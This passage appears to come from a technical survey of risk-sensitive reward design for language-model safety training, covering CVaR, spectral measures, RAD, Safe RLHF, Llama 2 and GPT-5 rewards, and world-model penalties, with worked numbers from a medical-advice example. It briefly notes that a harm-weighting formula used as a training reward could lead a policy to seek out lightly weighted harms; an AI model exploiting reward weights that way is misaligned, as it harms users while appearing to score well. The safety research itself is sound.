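With α = 0.1 and η = 5, responses scoring 6 and 9 both get a u of 5, while a response scoring 4 gets −5 and one scoring 3 gets −15. Improving a response's score therefore raises u only below the cutoff of 5, where each additional point of score raises u by ten.

The risk level α enters the model through five small sets of extra weights in its attention layers, and a separate small network sets their mixture for each α. This adds about 1% to the parameter count of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but which may not be the best policy.

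They compared the new policy with models trained by the earlier method at a fixed α. For each test prompt, they sampled 64 responses and averaged the worst 20% or 80%. The safety score is the negative of a harmfulness estimate, and the film-review score is a classifier's probability that the review is positive. Pythia-70M had these results:

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
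|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Cautious training greatly raised the worst safety scores, and it also raised the average over the worst 80% from 8.74 to 9.14. A model trained for α = 0.9 should do well on this average, so its lower score suggests that training had not found a good policy even for its own objective. On film reviews, cautious training lowered the average by 0.10, as expected, but the standard deviation between runs was about 0.25, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

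The adjustable policy matched or slightly exceeded the better fixed model in every column. Its α setting also had the intended effect. When Liu and colleagues raised it from 0.16 to 0.46, the safety score for the worst 20% of responses fell from 8.55 to 6.12. Describing the desired risk level in the prompt of an untrained model worked poorly.

They repeated the experiments with Pythia-2.8B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All 20 safety scores of the fixed-risk Pythia-2.8B models are exactly 0.05 higher than those of the 70-million-parameter models, and all 20 for Llama are 0.11 or 0.12 higher. Separate training runs would not normally differ by a constant, so these figures are weak evidence that the method works for larger models. The main tests also scored responses with the models that had provided the training reward, though a separate language-model judge gave broadly similar rankings.

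*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) found that training on preferences with CVaR or entropic objectives raised the average of the worst 25% of scores above that of a risk-neutral baseline. The gain was largest on prompts where the safety and preference labels disagreed.

Liu and colleagues note that no field seems to have an accepted procedure for choosing α. Studies of energy systems often try values between 0.1 and 0.01. With simulated consequences, a developer could choose α based on a tolerable rate of harm. In the medical example, A and B tie when the injury rate is α/22, so a developer who would accept a 1% risk of injury for the benefits of full advice should set α to 0.22. An adjustable α also lets someone deliberately make a model less cautious, and Liu and colleagues recommend restricting the range of α in medical and other high-stakes uses.

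### Weighting every outcome

CVaR ignores everything outside the tail, so two responses with the same worst 10% tie even if one is far better in the other 90%. Spectral risk measures avoid this by giving some weight to every part of the distribution. Chittepu and colleagues define them for costs, where higher is worse:

risk = ∫ w(q) · Q(q) dq, for q from 0 to 1

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, so Q(0.9) is the cost that 90% of outcomes do not exceed. The weights w(q) cannot be negative, must average 1, and must not fall as q rises, so worse outcomes never count for less than better ones. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of zero up to q = 0.9 and 10 beyond it gives the CVaR of the worst 10%. (Papers that use costs often call this α = 0.9, which can cause confusion.)

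If cost is the negative of value, the two medical responses receive these scores after conversion back to values:

| Weights | A: full advice | B: partial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.7 | 5 |
| Linear, 2q | 3.5 | 5 |
| Power, 3q² | 0.4 | 5 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −23 | 5 |

The linear weights reproduce the score of 3.5 that Buchak's formula gave with squared probabilities, because for this example they are the same calculation.

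A mixture of the mean and CVaR is also a spectral measure. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses one to steer diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. For any fixed cutoff η, the problem has the same form as the risk-neutral one with adjusted values, so existing sampling methods still work. The only remaining step is to find the best η. In the medical example, giving CVaR 6% of the weight is enough to put partial advice ahead.

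### Stochastic dominance

A developer who cannot settle on one set of weights might look for a policy that is at least as good as the old one under all of them. A policy meets this standard if it has first-order stochastic dominance over the old one, meaning that its loss is no higher at any quantile. It is then at least as good under every spectral measure. Dominance often leaves two policies unranked. For example, full advice is better than partial advice at 97% of the quantiles and worse at the other 3%, so neither dominates.

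Chittepu and colleagues built a training method around this idea, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It maximizes a helpfulness reward with a KL penalty, subject to a constraint on the costs of the policy's responses, pooled across prompts:

∫ w(q) · max(0, Q₀(q) − Q(q)) dq ≥ κ

Q₀ is the reference policy's cost at each quantile, Q is the trained policy's, and κ is the required improvement. The constraint adds up the improvement at quantiles where the trained policy's cost is lower and ignores those where it is higher, so it does not enforce dominance by itself.

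In the medical example, suppose the reference policy always gives partial advice, the new policy always gives full advice, and each simulated future counts as a separate cost. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.97 × 5 = 4.85, which satisfies a requirement of κ = 4 even though the new policy injures 3% of users. Weighting by CVaR does not fix this. The improvement among the worst 10% of outcomes is then 3.5, which would satisfy κ = 3, but the constraint leaves out a deterioration of 31.5, so the CVaR becomes 28 points worse.

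Chittepu and colleagues prove that the risk falls by at least κ minus the omitted deterioration. They state that the full guarantee requires this deterioration to vanish, and that in practice it typically approaches zero late in training. A developer who needs the guarantee should also place an upper limit on the deterioration, because the constraint's slope is zero at any quantile where the new policy is worse. (RAD smooths the constraint slightly for training, which softens this.)

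The experiments compared the method with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost instead. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and averaged results over three runs. A learned cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe, and a learned reward model scored their helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini also compared responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

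| RAD weights | Safe responses | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% | Similar |
| VaR | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% | Lower |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% | Lower |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% / 28.9% | Lower |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% / 20.7% | Similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% | Similar |
| Wang (based on the normal distribution) | 96% | 24.7% / 25.5% | Similar |

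Safe RLHF produced 93% safe responses, and the model before reinforcement learning produced 55%. Five of the seven RAD versions therefore beat Safe RLHF on this measure. The versions with equal and VaR weights did not, although Chittepu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. CVaR produced the highest share of safe responses but made the model less helpful. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its tail cost was lower, which is the trade-off CVaR is designed to make. Power and exponential weights gave the best overall results, with more safe responses, similar helpfulness and the largest margins on HarmBench, though those margins were only 8 to 10 percentage points.

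All seven versions still had a lower weighted risk than the reference policy after the omitted deterioration was subtracted.

### How few samples a tail leaves

A tail measure discards most of its data. With 100 simulated futures, it averages only the worst ten at α = 0.10 and uses only the worst one at α = 0.01. If the true injury rate for full advice is 3%, the estimated CVaR of full advice at α = 0.10 has a standard error of about 19, ten times that of the mean. About 5% of the time, none of the 100 futures contains an injury, so full advice scores 10 and ranks first.

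CVaR is even harder to estimate when harms are rarer. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 futures has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. Suppose a future with the harm is worth −100 and every other future is worth +10. The true CVaR at α = 0.01 is −1. An estimate from 100 futures is +10 if the harm does not appear and −100 if it does, so it is never close to the true value. A 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once requires about 3,000 futures for each response.

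Training on responses has the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues' algorithm draws 32 responses per prompt, so about three fall in the tail at α = 0.1 and usually none at α = 0.01. Their bound on the squared error of the cutoff's training signal grows as 1/α², so it is 100 times larger at α = 0.01 than at α = 0.1.

A cautious method can be more dangerous than a standard one when it has too little tail experience to learn from. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) trained several agents to defend a simulated computer network. With CVaR reweighting, 9.0% of episodes were catastrophic, compared with 1.5% for a standard method. The paper attributes this to a training run too short to supply the varied episodes that CVaR requires.

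### Sampling bad outputs on purpose

The shortage gets worse as training succeeds, because an improving policy produces fewer bad outputs to learn from. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a second language model that learns to produce them. Its target is the policy's own distribution, tilted toward low rewards:

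target(y) ∝ π(y|x) · e^(−t · r(x, y))

where t sets the strength of the tilt. If a policy gives a response with reward −5 once in 1,000 times and otherwise gives responses with reward 5, then t = 0.5 raises the bad response's share to about 13%. The tilt keeps the search on bad outputs that the policy might really produce.

The two models train together. At each step, the policy generates responses and learns from their rewards as usual. The second model generates candidate bad outputs, the algorithm weights them to match the target, and the policy directly lowers their probability. The second model also learns to cover as many kinds of bad output as it can, because if it kept finding the same failure, the others would remain uncorrected.

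In a small experiment, a language model completed "This man is a" with just two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact total probability of completions containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly at all. The new method continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

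They also tested models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. The method needs about twice the computation per step, so they gave the standard methods twice as many policy updates. It still achieved a better balance between average reward and bad outputs, especially where bad outputs were already rare. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack, but that test used only ten prompts.

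These advantages appeared when the policy had nearly finished improving. With a weaker KL penalty, training took longer to converge, and the standard methods did much better with their extra updates. A model that already behaves well may also produce too few bad outputs for the second model to learn from. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a capable model trained to produce harmful text could do damage if someone stole or released it.

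Their method finds bad responses, but a developer could adapt it to futures by training a forecaster to propose bad ones. Suppose this training raises the share of sampled futures that contain a particular harm from 0.1% to 20%. A sample of 100 would then contain about 20 examples of the harm, and each would need a weight of 0.1/20 = 0.005 to restore the original probability. The estimated rate would be about 16 times as precise as one from ordinary sampling. Without the weights, the reward would be calculated as if the harm occurred in one in five futures instead of one in 1,000. The weights come from the forecaster's own probabilities, so the estimate is only as accurate as those probabilities.

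Another way to estimate a rare tail is to extrapolate from the worst cases in a modest sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studied a method that gives each prompt a risk score and fits a line to the highest scores. If one prompt in 10 scores above 2 and one in 100 scores above 4, the line predicts that one in 1,000 will score above 6. On real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the worst risk for all eleven language models tested. Its predictions can be far off when the sample is missing a rare kind of prompt.

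Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models to have more predictable tails by including the forecast error in the training loss. This reduced the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to protect a password, and reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 in a simulated grid with rare traps. The training also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as, or more than, training directly against that risk.

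## Heavier penalties for predicted harms

Tail measures give extra weight to the outcomes that rank worst. A developer can instead identify the harms in a forecast and penalize them more heavily, wherever they rank. The main question is how heavy the penalty should be, and the severity of the harms and the burden of the precautions give a starting point.

### The cost-ratio threshold

Suppose a precaution costs c and always prevents a harm that would cost h. Taking the precaution means losing c for certain. Skipping it means losing h with probability p, or p · h on average. The precaution therefore has the lower expected cost when

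p > c/h

In the medical example, the precaution is to give partial advice (response B) instead of full advice (response A). The user then gets 5 points instead of 10, a loss of 5. An injury lowers the score from +10 to −100, a loss of 110. The threshold is therefore 5/110, the break-even injury rate of about 4.5% found earlier.

Another version of the rule counts the cost of a precaution only when it turns out to be unnecessary. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, define c_FP as the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive) and c_FN as the cost of failing to act when action was needed (a false negative). Acting is then best when

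p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

For instance, if needless support for a student costs 100 and failing to support one who then drops out costs 1,000, the threshold is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. In the medical example, needless caution costs 5 and missing an injury costs 105 (the difference between 5 and −100), so the threshold is again 5/110. The two formulas give the same threshold if each uses costs defined for it. Using one formula's costs in the other makes little difference for a rare disaster, but with costs of 1 and 2 it changes the threshold from 50% to 33%.

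### Predicting what a code change will break

A coding agent's change to one program can pass all of that program's tests and still break other software that depends on it. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Software World Models*, trained a language model to predict this damage. To collect training data, they made a change in a test system, recorded which dependent components broke, restored the system, and tried other changes from the same state.

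The forecaster lists the components it predicts will break. Each component's break probability is the fraction of sampled lists that include it. Before making the change, the agent updates every component whose break probability exceeds the ratio of the update penalty to the breakage penalty. The penalty is 0.05 for each update and 0.25 for each broken component, so the threshold is 0.2. With 64 sampled lists, the agent updates any component that appears in at least 13.

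The agent can also pay to check whether a component would break. A check that costs k is worthwhile when

k + p · c < min(c, p · h)

The left side is the penalty for checking plus the expected penalty for an update if the check finds a problem. The right side is the penalty for the better choice without checking. If the penalty for checking is 0.01, a check is worthwhile when the probability of a break is between 5% and 80%. Outside that range, the agent is already sure enough to act without checking.

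The standard alternative, static analysis, follows the dependencies recorded in the code. It marks each component as affected or not, in effect a probability of 0 or 1, so its recommendations are the same whether a breakage is twice as bad as an update or fifty times as bad. Su and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of predicted breakages that happened with the share of actual breakages that were predicted. On 90 forecasts for unfamiliar synthetic systems, static analysis had an F1 of 0.431, against 0.571 for the trained forecaster. The forecaster's advantage came from hidden connections, which the recorded dependencies omit. Static analysis did better where the records were complete.

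On 40 planning tasks, where the maximum return was 1 before any penalties, the threshold rule averaged 0.757 with the forecaster's probabilities, and static analysis averaged 0.685. Checking every component did better than either, with a return of 0.826 when the penalty per check was 0.01 and 0.780 when it was 0.02. A supervised scorer that estimated each component's risk directly also planned better than the language model. Forecasting consequences is most useful when checking them is expensive or impossible, as it is with medical advice.

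### Which errors matter

F1 weights a missed breakage and a false alarm equally, but their costs differ. Suppose ten components will break. One forecaster lists only five of them. Another lists all ten, plus ten that would have been fine. Both have an F1 of 0.67. At the prices above, relying on the first costs 1.50 (five updates and five breakages) and relying on the second costs 1.00 (twenty updates). If a breakage cost only 0.10, the first forecaster would be better, because relying on it would cost 0.75 and relying on the second would still cost 1.00.

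Su and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. They took the true lists of breakages and added random errors until the F1 matched that of the trained forecaster. The corrupted lists were better for choosing which of several changes to make, but the trained forecaster was better for deciding which components to update. Forecast accuracy alone therefore did not determine how good the decisions were. The kind of error mattered too, and which kind was worse depended on the decision. (The comparison for updates relied on interpolating between two levels of added error, so it is less direct.)

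A developer who plans to penalize harms heavily should test the forecaster on the decisions its scores will influence. A forecaster can be accurate overall and still tend to miss the few outcomes that cause most of the harm.

### Choosing a weight

The simplest heavier penalty multiplies the value of each predicted harm by a weight w. Full advice then scores

0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100w = 9.7 − 3w

This falls below partial advice's score of 5 once w exceeds 4.7/3, or about 1.57. The weight also lowers the injury rate at which partial advice wins, to 5/(10 + 100w):

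| Weight w | Score of A | B wins if the injury rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 4.5% |
| 1.57 | 5.0 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.4% |
| 5 | −5.3 | 1.0% |
| 10 | −20.3 | 0.5% |

The weight has no effect on the reward for a response with no predicted harms, however uneven its benefits are, whereas changing α in conditional value at risk can change that reward.

To apply the weight, a developer has to decide which outcomes count as harms, and that choice can change which option wins. On the scale used here, harms are outcomes below zero. Subtracting 10 from every value would leave the ordinary comparison between A and B unchanged, but partial advice would now be worth −5. If the weight applied to every negative value, A would score −3.3w and B would score −5w, so full advice would win whatever the weight.

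### Severity, correction and double counting

A developer might choose w = 2 because an injury is twice as bad as the value of −100 implies. The weight then reflects severity, and better forecasts would not change it. The developer might instead choose w = 2 because the forecaster is known to predict only half of the injuries that occur. In that case the weight corrects for the forecaster's error, and the developer should remove it once the forecaster is fixed.

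A severity weight changes the value of an injury, whereas a correction should change the injury rate. The severity weight gives full advice a score of 3.7. Doubling the rate from 3% to 6% gives a lower score, 3.4, because it also removes the benefit that the additional injured users would have received. If both problems are real, the calculation should include both adjustments, and an injury worth −200 at a rate of 6% gives a score of −2.6.

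A correction needs to be based on evidence from the kind of question the forecaster will face. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, for decisions such as whether to block a message. One model's scores differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points on a moderation dataset and 29 points on a dataset for filtering documents, so no single correction would suit both.

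They also set a limit on the share of approved cases that turn out to be harmful, or of discarded documents that turn out to be relevant. Simple ways of choosing a threshold, such as taking the scores at face value, exceeded the limit in roughly half of the settings. Learn Then Test exceeded it in 7.8%. This method tries candidate thresholds on labeled cases held out from training, and accepts one only if its results would be unlikely if the true risk were above the limit. With a limit of 5% and 90% confidence, a threshold needs at least 45 approved cases to pass, even with no errors. If no threshold passes, the system always takes the cautious action.

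A developer who corrects for understated harms and then adds a pessimistic bound for the same reason counts the same doubt twice. Suppose the forecaster predicts an injury rate of 2%, and the developer suspects that the true rate could be as high as 4%. Doubling the predicted rate or using 4% as an upper bound gives full advice a score of 5.6, which is still higher than the score for partial advice. But if one part of the training system doubles the rate and another part doubles the result to get an upper bound, the rate becomes 8%, although nothing supports a rate that high. The score for full advice then falls to 1.2, and partial advice scores higher.

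A correction and a bound can be used together if the bound covers only the doubt that remains after the correction. Suppose 400 injuries occurred in 10,000 real cases where the forecaster predicted a 2% risk. The corrected rate is 4%, and a one-sided 95% upper bound on it is about 4.3%. Full advice then scores 5.2, which is still the highest score. If a developer would drop a weight after learning the exact injury rate, that weight reflects doubt about the rate, so it may overlap with a confidence bound or a penalty for disagreement.

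### Weights for likelihood and severity

Forecasts in words need weights of another kind. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, built a system that decides whether a chatbot can safely comply with a request. A language model lists the people whom compliance could affect, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. It labels the likelihood of each effect as low, medium or high and its extent as minor, significant, substantial or major, and it marks whether the effect is immediate. The harmfulness score adds up all the effects:

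harmfulness = Σ γ · W_action · W_likelihood · W_extent · W_immediacy

Each W is the weight for a category or label, and γ discounts effects that are delayed or beneficial. Benefits enter with a negative sign. If the likelihood weights were probabilities and the extent weights were losses, the formula would give an expected loss.

The researchers instead fitted the 28 parameters to 500 labeled requests, half harmful and half benign. The fitted system predicted such labels with an average F1 of 0.81 on public benchmarks, compared with less than 0.72 for earlier moderation systems. But the fitted weights are a poor guide to rare disasters, because effects with a low likelihood had a weight near zero and major harms counted no more than significant ones. A benefit counted only 7.59% as much as a harm.

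By that last figure, a harm counts about 13 times as much as a benefit, far more than the weight of 1.57 that tips the medical example. Yet an injury with a 3% risk, which would probably be labeled "low", would hardly count. The fitted weights reflect what separates harmful requests from benign ones in a dataset, not how much a small chance of serious injury should matter. The sum also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the consequences, because one harm listed as three similar effects can count three times.

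Li and colleagues designed the weights to be adjustable, so a developer could replace the fitted values with the probabilities and severities of harms. They meant the formula for screening requests. Using it as a training reward would give the policy an incentive to seek out harms whose labels carry little weight.

### A safety score that overrides helpfulness

Meta's report on its language model, *Llama 2* (2023), describes a reward that switches between two scores instead of adding them. One reward model scored helpfulness, H, and another scored safety, S, both between 0 and 1. The combined score was

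- S(x, y), if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit an unsafe response or if S(x, y) < 0.15
- H(x, y), otherwise

The developers then converted the result to log-odds and rescaled it before subtracting the KL penalty.

This rule never trades safety against helpfulness. On a tagged prompt, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a lower safety score. On an untagged prompt, the safety score has no effect unless it falls below 0.15, in which case it alone determines the reward. For example, an untagged response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14. Small errors in the safety score near the threshold can therefore change the reward greatly.

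At the threshold of 0.15, 89% of the responses that the safety model flagged in Meta's test set were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of all the unsafe ones. Many unsafe responses to untagged prompts would therefore be rewarded for helpfulness alone, so most of the caution in this design comes from the tags. If the safety score were an exact probability that a response is safe, a cutoff of 0.15 would mean overriding helpfulness only when the probability of harm exceeded 85%. By the cost-ratio rule, that makes sense only if a precaution is 85% as bad as the harm.

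### Limits with an adjustable multiplier

Instead of choosing a weight, a developer can choose how much harm to allow and let training find the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a separate cost model C for harm, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones. They first stated the goal as maximizing helpfulness with no response costing more than 0. Because this is hard to enforce for every response, they replaced it with a limit t on the average:

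maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ t

They used a limit of 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. To solve the problem, training maximizes E[R] − μ · (E[C] − t), where the multiplier μ acts as the weight on harm. It changes after each update according to

ln μ_new = ln μ + a · μ · (E[C] − t)

where a is a learning rate. If μ is 1, a is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 points above the limit, μ rises to about 1.08. It keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, and falls when the policy is safer than required. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same kind of update to models that handle images as well as text.

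The medical example shows what weight a limit implies. Suppose the helpfulness score leaves out injuries, so full advice scores 9.7 and partial advice 5, and the limit applies to the probability of injury. If the limit is one injury per 100 answers, the policy can give full advice at most a third of the time. With β = 1 and a policy that starts out equally likely to give full or partial advice, the multiplier on the probability of injury settles at about 180, which is the same as valuing an injury at −100 and using a weight of 1.8. A limit of two injuries per 100 answers gives a weight of about 1.3. The weight also depends on the KL penalty. With β = 10, the stricter limit needs a weight of 3.9 because the stronger penalty makes it harder to move the policy away from even odds.

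Since the limit applies to the average over all prompts, a policy can meet it while giving dangerous answers to some questions, as long as its other answers are safe enough. Suppose only one question in ten carries any risk, and full advice on those questions injures 8% of the users who ask them. Overall, 0.8% of users are injured, which is within a limit of 1%. The multiplier, and with it the penalty for injuries, therefore falls toward zero. The policy then gives full advice on the risky questions, even though full advice has a mean value of only 1.2 there, compared with 5 for partial advice.

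Later methods change the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires the policy to be safe with high statistical confidence. RAD, discussed in the previous section, constrains the distribution of costs.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of their method to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The multiplier was not the only cause of these improvements, because each round used new human labels and the last two added prompts from deliberate attacks on the model.

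A more direct test compared the first round with training on R − ν · C for seven fixed values of ν between 0.01 and 100. High and low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. The middle weights, 1 and 2, did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier, in GPT-4's judgment. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should have the same best policy as the adjustable multiplier. The multiplier's advantage must therefore come from finding a value between those tested or from how the weight changed during training, and the experiment does not separate the two.

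### Fixed penalties

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that the multiplier makes training unstable and guarantees the limit only on average across training iterations. They keep the limit but use a fixed penalty for exceeding it:

maximize E[R(x, y)] − λ · max(0, E[C(x, y)] − t)

Here λ is the weight on harm above the limit, whereas in earlier sections it was the weight on uncertainty. They prove that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε and is at least as helpful as the best policy that stays within the limit.

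In the proof, the best policy under the penalty must do at least as well on this objective as the best policy that obeys the limit, which incurs no penalty. The first policy's penalty therefore can't exceed the difference in helpfulness between the two. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, that difference is at most R_max, so the excess is at most R_max/λ. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, which the theorem's wording allows, the difference can be twice as large, and λ must be doubled to keep the same bound.

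The required weight grows quickly. With rewards between 0 and 10, keeping the excess below 0.01 requires a λ of 1,000. In practice, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, so the theorem does not apply to the models they tested as precisely as its name suggests. They also acknowledge that their limit applies to the expected cost and not to each response, so safe answers can still offset dangerous ones.

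People compared the new model's responses with those of Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the new model won 54% of comparisons for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. The researchers had replaced the cost model as well as the penalty, and the old cost model often rated safe responses as unsafe. It rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe, apparently because the text mentioned lock picking. Of 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF, it classified only 94 as safe. The new cost model classified 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed about 714 of these. Better cost scores could therefore explain much of the improvement. Accurate scores matter more as the penalty grows, because a heavier weight increases the penalty for false alarms as well as for real harms.

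A penalty can also apply to each violation separately. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents received a reward for completing tasks, minus a penalty if they broke a stated requirement. After training, they did more legitimate work than the original model and committed fewer violations that earned reward. In one pair of tasks, their use of external requests rose from 9 to 17 when the rules permitted more, and they committed no violations, so they had not simply learned to avoid the restricted resources. The penalties were for violations that had already happened, which are easier to identify than harms that a forecaster expects.

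### Penalties graded by severity

OpenAI used a product of two scores to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the reward as

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that follows the safety policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

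The reward can never fall below zero, so the worst violation scores the same as a harmless response that helps nobody. If the product were averaged over simulated futures, it would understate severe harms, as the judge's scale of 1 to 9 did earlier. Suppose full advice scored 1 when it helped and 0 when it caused an injury, and partial advice scored 0.5. Full advice would have the higher average score until the injury rate reached 50%. The formula can reflect a small risk of a terrible outcome only if the grader accounts for that risk when scoring the response itself. In the medical example, the grader would have to give full advice an s below 0.5 because of a 3% risk. OpenAI's graders do score the response itself, using a written policy for each type of content.

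Credit for indirect help also lowers the threshold, by reducing the reward that caution gives up. If partial advice came with a useful referral and was worth 8 points instead of 5, it would score only 2 points less than successful full advice. The threshold would drop from 4.5% to 2/110, or 1.8%, and partial advice would have the higher expected reward at an injury rate of 3% without any extra weight on the injury.

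In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two similar models, one to refuse unsafe requests and one with the new method. On prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers rated 87% of the first model's responses and 90% of the second's safe. The reviewers found the second model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first more helpful in 30%. The models also learned from different examples before reinforcement learning, so the comparison tests the whole method, not just the formula.

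The remaining failures were also less severe. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5's reasoning version carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for the older model o3. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair shifted in the same direction.

### Whether models act on stated costs

All these formulas apply the weights outside the language model. A developer could instead state the penalties for mistakes in a prompt and let the model choose the better response. Yamin and colleagues tested this approach with six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They turned records from 20 datasets, in areas such as medicine and finance, into short descriptions and asked each model for the probability of an event. They then presented the same evidence with two possible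 actions and the penalty for each mistake, and asked for a probability and a decision.

When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. Larger models did little better. Asking for reasoning reduced this to 5% to 8% for three of the larger models. The stated probabilities also changed when the prompt included costs, although the evidence was the same. Without written reasoning, the typical change was 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation between answers.

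Such a shift could cause more double counting. If a forecaster raises its estimated probability of an injury because the prompt describes the injury as terrible, and the reward then weights the injury by severity, the injury's seriousness counts twice. Lowering the estimate would cancel some of the intended caution.

The researchers got better results by fine-tuning the models to keep their original probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. When they reasoned in writing, three of the larger models made the wrong choice less than 2% of the time if the costs appeared in a familiar form, such as an insurance decision. They did worse with forms they had not seen in training, and some did worse on these than before fine-tuning. Without written reasoning, error rates on the least familiar forms were still between 16% and 43%.

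The models also tended to overlook missing costs. The researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half of the cases. Without written reasoning, the original models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, only 11% to 43% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. These tests measure whether a model's decisions follow from its own probabilities, not whether those probabilities are right, and Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the largest models are fairly consistent. The software world model's design is safer for a training reward. Its forecaster predicts what will break without being told the costs, and a separate formula applies the threshold.

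## Consequences that unfold over many steps

An AI agent that manages a treatment plan or a software project takes many actions, and the result of each one affects what it can do next. Scoring an action requires the forecaster to predict a chain of events, and errors build up along the chain. The developer also has to decide whether to apply caution at every step or once to the whole path. The two approaches can give very different scores for the same forecast.

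### How errors build up

Each prediction in a chain starts from the one before it. If a forecaster gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a ten-step forecast is completely right only about 60% of the time. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) measured the effect in models that generate video of the results of a series of actions. The consistency score of one model, WAN 2.1, fell from about 90% to 30% over nine actions, and most of the models were below 75% after five or six.

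Short forecasts avoid the largest errors but leave out late consequences. For example, a three-month forecast of a treatment's effects cannot include an injury in month six. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a forecast can be useful over a short period without showing that a plan is safe in the long run.

### Penalties inside a world model

Offline reinforcement learning faces this problem in a severe form. A policy can practice for thousands of steps inside a world model learned from old data, and it tends to drift toward situations where the model is too optimistic. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

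penalized reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and u is an upper bound on the model's error in predicting the next state.

The penalty comes from an exact formula for the forecast's error. Let G(s, a) be the amount by which the model's prediction of the next state overstates the value of what follows. The policy's true return is then

true return = E[ Σ γᵗ · (r(sₜ, aₜ) − γ · G(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

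where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The average is over the model's imagined paths, so the developer does not need to know the real ones. G itself is unknown, but it cannot exceed the prediction error u multiplied by a constant c that reflects how much the values of states can differ. Setting λ = γc therefore makes the penalized return a lower bound on the true one.

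The bound requires a large penalty. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a state's value can range from 0 to 100, so λ is 99. If the model could be wrong by one percentage point about the probability of some event at the next step, the penalty is 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues replaced u with a heuristic based on the variance that the learned model predicts. This worked well on standard benchmarks but does not guarantee a lower bound.

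*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead. It calls a state-action pair "known" if the model's error there is guaranteed to be small. Any other pair sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step forever. A policy's return in this pessimistic world can exceed its true return only by terms that shrink as the model improves. Yu and colleagues suggest that their gradual penalty has an advantage because a policy can take a few uncertain steps and then go back to familiar states, whereas HALT is permanent.

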